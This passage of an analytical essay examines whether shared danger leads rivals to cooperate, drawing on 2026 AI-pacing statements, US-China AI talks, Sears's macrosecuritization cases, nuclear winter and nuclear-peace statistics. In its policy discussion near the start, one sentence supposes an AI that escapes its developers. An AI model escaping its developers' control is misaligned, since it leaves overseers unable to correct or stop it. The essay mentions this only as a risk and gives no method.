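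Root (2026) gives another reason for doubt in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In the simplest version of his game between the United States and China, economic growth is highest when both cooperate, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other instead. A government that had built the means to stop a reckless project could also use them against a safe one that was merely ahead, and give the same justification.

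*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends nearly the opposite policy. It also draws on the Cold War, but concludes that the United States should make its AI industry better able to withstand attack, so that rivals gain less by attacking it. This resembles putting missiles on submarines. The policy should help if the main danger is that rivals will fight over AI. But a project that is harder to attack is also harder for anyone else to stop, which is a problem if the main danger is an AI that escapes its developers.

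### The calls to slow down in 2026

The heads of the leading AI companies have started to say in public that development should slow. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier", to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon said they agreed. In July, 1,386 employees of such companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

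Companies could sincerely say all this in any of the three models. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would want a binding agreement but would keep racing without one. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, such statements could have more effect, because each firm wants to pace if the others will. A public promise to pace is then believable, as pledges were among students who knew the threshold. At low risk, a firm would break the promise.

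The employees' letter hints at which situation its signatories think they are in, since people who expected the companies to slow down by themselves would have less reason to ask governments for help. Some critics suspect a different motive and warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies from new competitors. A company could want that protection and also fear disaster, since a rule that slowed everyone might help with both.

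A company that slows down can delay the most advanced AI by no more than its lead, unless its rivals slow down too. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the leader is 0.1 units ahead, and its rival could make up that distance in 0.1 units of time at full speed. If the leader slows to the pace of safety research, the rival overtakes it and carries on. The most advanced system is then always 0.1 units less capable than it would have been. By the same reasoning, if a company with a two-month lead stopped permanently, it would delay the most advanced AI by at most two months.

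Public support from four company heads is therefore weak evidence of cooperation. A leading firm visibly slowing down and its rivals then doing the same would be stronger evidence, as would all of them letting outsiders examine their unreleased models.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms, but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. The two governments opened a new series of talks on AI in September 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying the first session took place during a round of trade negotiations. Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two sides agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the next round was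 due in November.

The U.S. and Chinese governments used different names for what they had agreed to discuss. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese government's version, which uses "AI" throughout. The difference is probably harmless, but it would matter if the two sides ever had to define which systems an agreement covered.

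Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. Like the hotline, it requires little of either side, because a government that warns its rival about a runaway system also protects itself and doesn't have to give up any research. But the leaders who used the hotline knew what a nuclear crisis looked like, while Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which AI incidents would be serious enough to report. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

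Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described the American aims on 10 November. According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow development.

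Trump and Xi then discussed AI themselves when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had talked about superintelligence and were both very interested in it, but he did not define the term. The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue that month.

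The rule on military decisions is broader than the one Biden and Xi agreed to in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, because a human can be "involved" in a decision without making it. Neither rule limits how powerful an AI either country may build.

This is a limited agreement. Judging by the models, the two governments found these parts easiest because neither gives up much ground in the race by reporting accidents or sharing testing methods. Fudenberg and Koh's results imply that shared testing would also make mutual pacing easier to sustain if it sped up safety research in both countries. But mutual pacing requires each side to know how far the other's unreleased systems have advanced, and the incident channel would reveal only what had already gone wrong.

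The United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the chip dispute was still unresolved afterwards. In the example, export controls could make restraint easier for Washington by reducing the chance that China deploys first. But Beijing may see them as proof that Washington means to win, and so think the United States more likely to deploy regardless of what China does.

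## Does shared danger predict agreement across historical cases?

Any agreement between rivals, or failure to agree, has several possible causes, but comparing many cases might show whether shared danger itself makes agreement more likely. The political scientist Nathan Sears attempted this in a dissertation at the University of Toronto. He defended it in October 2022, months before his death (Lecavalier, 2023). Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, writes that Sears set out to explain why the great powers had agreed that some dangers threatened humanity's existence and required extraordinary action, but had refused to treat other dangers that way.

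### Sears's ten cases

Sears drew on securitization theory, which holds that a problem becomes a matter of security when someone with authority declares that it threatens the survival of something people value, and the audience accepts emergency measures against it. A larger danger does not always get more attention. McDonald (2024), in *Emergency measures*, points out that terrorism was prominent on Western security agendas early this century, although climate change is a more fundamental threat to life.

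People usually want to protect their own nation, but Sears studied attempts to treat a threat to all humanity as a security emergency, which he called "macrosecuritization". He counted an attempt as a failure if states did not do enough to reduce or neutralise the danger, and the successes were only partial. The table lists his ten cases. Its last column is not part of his coding.

| Case | Outcome | What agreement required of the great powers |
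|---|---|---|
| **International control of atomic energy** | Failure | Giving up bombs, or the project to build them |
| **Spread of nuclear weapons** | Success | Little, since five states could keep their weapons |
| **Biological weapons** | Success | Giving up weapons the United States had already renounced |
| **Ozone hole** | Success | Replacing a limited group of chemicals |
| **Nuclear winter** | Success | No treaty dealt with it directly |
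| **Global warming** | Failure | Burning much less coal, oil and gas |
| **Climate emergency** | Failure | The same, but faster |
| **Prohibition of nuclear weapons** | Failure | Giving up every nuclear weapon |
| **Artificial intelligence** | Failure | Perhaps giving up a lead in a new technology |
| **Biodiversity loss** | Failure | Limits on farming, logging and fishing |

Sears concluded that the outcome depends on whether the great powers reach a consensus or remain rivals. Nobody has the authority to declare an emergency on behalf of humanity, so the decision is left to them. Restraint makes sense to leaders who see the weapon or the gas as the threat, but they may instead see the rival as the threat and try to get ahead. Macrosecuritization fails, he wrote, when "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

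He named three conditions that affect which view wins: how stable the balance of power is, how strong the domestic groups on each side are, and what leaders believe about the threat. He studied three of the cases in detail: atomic control in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014.

### Is this an explanation?

"Consensus" is very close in meaning to the agreement it is supposed to explain. If a researcher infers that the great powers had a consensus from the fact that they signed a treaty, the claim that consensus led to the treaty is true by definition. Consensus explains something only if the researcher can measure consensus or rivalry before knowing the outcome.

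General hostility between states is easy to observe beforehand, but it does not predict the outcomes well. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, while they were backing opposite sides in Vietnam. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol even though it had no great-power rival to fear. Sears's three conditions are more promising because a historian can look for them in the period before a treaty. But deciding whether each condition was met takes a lot of judgement, and with three conditions and ten cases it is easy to find a combination that fits the outcomes.

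The sacrifice an agreement requires fits the cases about as well. Four of the ten cases concern nuclear weapons, and of those, two succeeded and two failed. The size of the common loss cannot explain the difference, because all four concern the same kind of war. The Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restricted countries that had no nuclear weapons, whereas a prohibition would take them away from countries that have them. But this explanation has the same weakness as Sears's, because anyone who fills in the last column of the table already knows how each case ended.

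Rivalry is also hard to separate from the risks of restraint, because giving up a weapon is more dangerous if an enemy may keep one. Sears's account is most useful for explaining how leaders come to see those risks. Two governments with the same weapons could judge the risks differently, depending on whether their advisers talk mostly about the bomb or the enemy.

The ten cases contain less evidence than their number suggests, because two are about the climate and four are about nuclear weapons, so they cover only six separate dangers. Some outcomes are also open to dispute. Belfield doubts that the Biological Weapons Convention was a success, given the Soviet programme that followed it, and suggests that Sears could have counted limits on missile defences as a success. Depending on how one decides those two questions, the great powers' record ranges from three successes in ten cases to five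 in eleven.

### Other explanations for the failures

Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, blame the system of sovereign states more than rivalry within it. They argue that this system depends on the assumption that human history will continue indefinitely, so anyone who says that humanity may soon end is also challenging the right of separate states to run the world. Officials respond by "eternalizing" the danger, or treating it as something humanity can live with indefinitely. Uchaev and Kvartalnov find this response in the debates on atomic control in the 1940s and on climate between 1987 and 1992.

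Their account describes a familiar pattern in which governments turn an emergency into a permanent agenda item. But the same system of states produced the ozone treaty, so the system alone cannot explain why some attempts fail. Both of their cases are failures, which makes it hard to tell whether officials talk differently when an attempt succeeds. They also say that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons has succeeded. Sears counted two partial successes, and researchers are unlikely to agree on what causes success while they disagree about which attempts succeeded.

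*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears's work to explain why states kept the bomb. A summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, argues that people disagreed about the danger when the weapon was new and giving it up would have been easiest. By the time they recognised the danger, governments had come to rely on the weapon to prevent major wars. Each generation gets most of that benefit but passes much of the risk on to its successors. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the risk would be about 8 per cent over a president's eight years in office and 63 per cent over a century.

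Surveys fit this account. Many Americans and Russians have told pollsters that a nuclear war might well kill them, yet few list it among their country's biggest problems. Researchers who studied such answers in 1986 found that people thought nuclear war was a worry for the distant future and that they could do nothing about it. We would expect the second reason from people who are not pivotal.

In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) raise a different objection, to Sears's (2020) proposal that security policy should aim at the survival of humanity. They argue that talk of a single humanity hides how unequally people cause and suffer from these dangers, and that it gives great power to whoever decides what humanity needs. They add that emergency measures tend to weaken ordinary politics, and they fear that powerful states would pursue their own interests in humanity's name.

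This affects what should count as a success in the dissertation's comparison, but it does not refute the comparison. A consensus among great powers may be an agreement to restrain everyone else. Critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have long described it that way, although many countries without the bomb also joined because they did not want their neighbours to have it.

### Nuclear winter

Among Sears's cases, nuclear winter is the clearest test of what fear of a common loss can do. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that fires after a nuclear war would fill the air with smoke. The following year five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, calculated that the smoke could block enough sunlight to bring freezing temperatures and famine. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, they concluded that even a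 war that was less than full-scale could do this, and that even a successful first strike would harm the whole world.

Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designed American nuclear weapons, reached a similar result in an internal study of August 1983. Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024) reprints a description of the study by the National Security Archive, an American research institute. The scientists imagined a war with about 6,300 warheads that burned 13 billion tonnes of buildings, forest and other fuel. Sunlight at the surface of the northern hemisphere could fall by 90 per cent or more, and the interiors of continents could cool by up to 30°C. The scientists warned that they did not know how much smoke the fires would produce or how long it would stay in the air.

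The main weakness in the theory of deterrence is that it relies on a devastated government to order retaliation. Nuclear winter appeared to remove this weakness, because smoke would ruin the attacker's harvests whatever the victim decided. In the earlier example of two states with vulnerable forces, suppose the forces remain vulnerable but smoke raises the attacker's loss from 10 to 90 if it attacks alone, and from 60 to 95 if both sides attack. Attacking is then better only if the rival is at least about 95 per cent likely to attack, up from 20 per cent.

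The Harvard Crimson's *Really Cold War* argued in February 1984 that if a first strike would destroy the attacker anyway, neither side needed forces that could survive one, and the arms race had lost its purpose. According to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), Sagan recommended reducing the world's arsenals to fewer than 1,000 weapons because he thought a nuclear winter was very unlikely below that level.

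A cautious military planner could accept the science and still reject the Crimson's conclusion. An enemy might use fewer weapons or avoid cities, hoping to produce too little smoke to cause a nuclear winter. A state that feared such an attack would still want missiles that could survive it. Each superpower already expected retaliation to ruin it, so nuclear winter added little to what it would lose in a war. The added danger was far greater for countries such as India and Brazil, where people might have starved after a war between the superpowers, but these countries had no part in the decision to start one.

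### How Washington and Moscow responded

American officials took nuclear winter seriously. Edward Teller, Livermore's founder, looked for ways to weaken the theory but conceded that nobody had ruled it out. The National Security Archive's *Nuclear Winter* (2022) shows that the Defense Nuclear Agency gave a briefing on "atmospheric trauma" in February 1984, and that President Reagan called nuclear winter "theoretically possible". In 1988 an interagency study predicted that a nuclear war would severely disrupt food supplies.

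It is harder to find a decision that changed as a result. In March 1985 the secretary of defence sent Congress the Pentagon's response, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger, 1985). Its discussion of policy implications covered deterrence, new strategic weapons, arms reductions and missile defence, all of which the administration was already pursuing. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*, a separate study for the Pentagon questioned the choice of targets and the value of civil defence, but it did not represent official policy.

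The evidence from Moscow is thinner. Soviet scientists published a simulation in September 1983, but they used an outdated American climate model and took their smoke assumptions from the American studies, so it was not an independent check. An American intelligence assessment of December 1984, reproduced in The Black Vault's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter*, stated that the Soviet leaders' private views were unknown. Gorbachev said years later that the research had given him a strong reason to act. He was in a position to know, but he was also explaining his own career and had many other reasons to want fewer weapons.

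Rubinson (2014), in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter*, argues that historians have been wrong to dismiss the theory of nuclear winter as mere politics, because it influenced the American debate and resonated in the Soviet Union. That is probably right about the debate, but the timing counts against a large, quick effect on policy. The scientists had sharply raised the estimated loss from a nuclear war, while the weapons and the rivalry remained much the same. If fear of a common loss were enough to produce agreement, the superpowers should soon have moved towards one. Instead, the Soviet Union walked out of the missile talks in November 1983 to protest new American missiles in Europe, and negotiations did not resume until March 1985.

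When reductions came under Gorbachev, the INF Treaty covered missiles according to their range, which has little to do with how much smoke their warheads would cause. The United States and Russia each still have more than five times as many nuclear weapons as Sagan's limit for the whole world. Sears's description of nuclear winter as a success therefore seems generous.

Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, asks why states still rely on nuclear weapons when a nuclear winter would destroy them too. He thinks the weapons have become part of these states' identity, which disarming would threaten. This may be true of some governments, but it is enough to explain their reliance by the fact that a country that disarms alone gives up its ability to retaliate and could still starve after a war between the others.

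### What scientists think now

In June 2025 a committee set up at the request of Congress published the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. Many older studies had assumed wars with tens of thousands of powerful warheads, an assumption that no longer matches the world's arsenals. The committee did no modelling of its own, but proposed that future studies use four cases: 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and a single explosion.

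Most of the disagreement is about smoke. Nobody knows how much of a modern city would burn, especially once the blast had turned it to rubble, or how much of the smoke would be black soot. How high the soot rose would matter even more, because rain and other processes clear the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, while soot that reached the stratosphere could stay there for years. These uncertainties add up, and the committee concluded that nobody can yet give precise estimates for any particular war. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate*, describes scientists as divided.

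This uncertainty weakens the case for Sagan's limit more than it weakens deterrence. A government planning a massive first strike would risk its own harvests if the smoke did not stay low. But a government deciding whether to cut its arsenal from 5,000 warheads to 4,000 cannot tell whether the cut would make a nuclear winter less likely. As in Barrett's theory, the cut is hard to justify because it may not bring arsenals below the threshold.

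### Do nuclear weapons prevent war?

Statistical studies can include many more cases, because each pair of states provides one observation a year. But they test only the weakest kind of cooperation, because they count wars and lesser clashes but not treaties.

Robert Rauchhaus's *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009) used a regression on records of pairs of states from the late nineteenth century to about 2000, controlling for other influences on war such as distance, alliances and relative power. It found that war was far less likely when both states had nuclear weapons, but that disputes and wars were both more likely when only one had them. The first result is consistent with the idea that mutual destruction deters war, and the second suggests that nuclear weapons on only one side do not keep the peace.

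Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller re-examined this work in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015) and found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs. Pairs with one nuclear state had more low-level conflict but not more wars, apparently because states take on wider interests after they acquire nuclear weapons.

They disagree mainly about how to treat an event that is missing from the data. Rauchhaus's records contained no war between two nuclear states. When a group has no wars, an ordinary regression of this kind keeps pushing its estimate of the risk towards zero. Bell and Miller calculated that the earlier work implied two nuclear states were 2.7 million times less likely to fight, a figure that a few decades of history could not support. They used a method designed for rare events, which gives more moderate estimates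 when there is little data, and took account of the 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan.

An invented example shows how little a record of no wars can prove. Suppose ordinary pairs of states fight one war in every 1,000 years of observation, and nuclear pairs have been observed for 500 years without a war. Even if nuclear weapons had no effect, there would be about a 61 per cent chance of seeing no war in that time. If Kargil counts as a war, the nuclear pairs have fought twice as often as the ordinary ones. Kargil is a borderline case, because the usual definition of war requires 1,000 battle deaths and estimates of the dead are near that number.

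Bell and Miller's data are consistent with nuclear weapons having either a moderate effect or none. Their method also counts any war as one event, whether it kills a thousand people or a hundred million. Nuclear weapons could make wars between great powers rarer and still increase the expected number of deaths from such wars.

### Why the record is misleading

*The Atomic Origins of Climate Science* (Lethal Heating, 2017) compares nuclear deterrence to a police car parked outside a house. If nobody robs the house, the owner may credit the police but cannot know whether a burglar was coming. A city could test whether patrols work by sending them to some streets and not others. Researchers cannot assign nuclear weapons to states that way, and the states that built them already had unusually dangerous enemies, so a simple comparison with other states would not isolate the weapons' effect.

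Treaties that require very little of their members are similarly weak evidence that danger led to cooperation, because states might have signed them for prestige or to limit someone else. The best evidence would be a demanding agreement that states had rejected until they understood the danger. Demanding agreements are the rarest kind, so most lists of successes consist largely of weak evidence.

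A danger also has to attract attention before anyone lists it. Martin (1988) explains in *Nuclear winter* that the revived peace movement of the early 1980s helped scientists find the effect. Nearly forty years after the bomb was first built, the editors of an environmental journal asked Crutzen to write about the atmosphere for a special issue on nuclear war. If scientists tend to discover dangers when many people already want action, lists of known dangers will make action look more common than it is. The opposite error is also possible, because a danger that governments dealt with early may look harmless in hindsight and be left out.

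Near misses do not fill the gap left by wars that did not happen. Historians can describe what happened in a submarine or a radar station, but nobody can measure the chance that it would have gone differently. Suppose the Cold War contained 20 serious incidents. If each had a 5 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, the world had only a 36 per cent chance of avoiding one, and its survival owed a good deal to luck. If each had a 0.1 per cent chance, survival was 98 per cent likely and the safeguards worked. Incidents in countries with closed archives may also never come to light.

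The long absence of nuclear war is weak evidence for the same reason. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have both had the bomb for 77 years without fighting a nuclear war. If the risk had been 5 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding war for that long would have been only about 2 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, it would have been 46 per cent, so the record cannot rule out an annual risk high enough to probably bring disaster within a century.

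Even that calculation depends on someone being alive to record the bad outcome. Imagine 1,000 planets with rival nuclear powers, each facing a 3 per cent chance every year of a war that kills everybody. After 77 years about 96 planets would still have historians, and all of them would report an unbroken peace, just as historians on safe planets would. Philosophers dispute how much people may infer from their own survival. The problem is less serious for smaller disasters, because a war that destroyed a few cities would leave plenty of witnesses. The absence of such a war since 1945 is therefore more informative than the absence of human extinction.

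### What a fair test would compare

A fairer test would compare proposals instead of dangers. "Nuclear weapons" is too broad to be a case, because governments accepted some proposals about them and rejected others. Researchers would list every serious proposal that rival governments considered in a given period, including little-known ones that went nowhere. They would then use documents written before each decision to estimate how much each government feared the disaster, how far it thought its own restraint would reduce the risk, what it would give up and whether it could detect cheating. As far as possible with famous events, the people making these estimates would not know whether the proposal was accepted.

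Researchers would also need a control group of agreements between the same rivals on matters that posed no common danger, such as the 1958 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to exchange students, scientists and films. If the two countries accepted proposals that required only small concessions as often on culture as on nuclear safety, fear would not explain their agreements.

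The most useful comparisons would be between cases that differ in only one respect. The partial test ban of 1963 and the complete ban that failed are one such pair. The discovery of nuclear winter changed the estimated loss from nuclear war but little else. The discovery of the ozone hole is a less clean example, because substitutes for CFCs were improving at about the same time. A few dozen such comparisons could show whether greater fear makes governments accept sacrifices they had previously refused, though they would not yield a precise probability of agreement.
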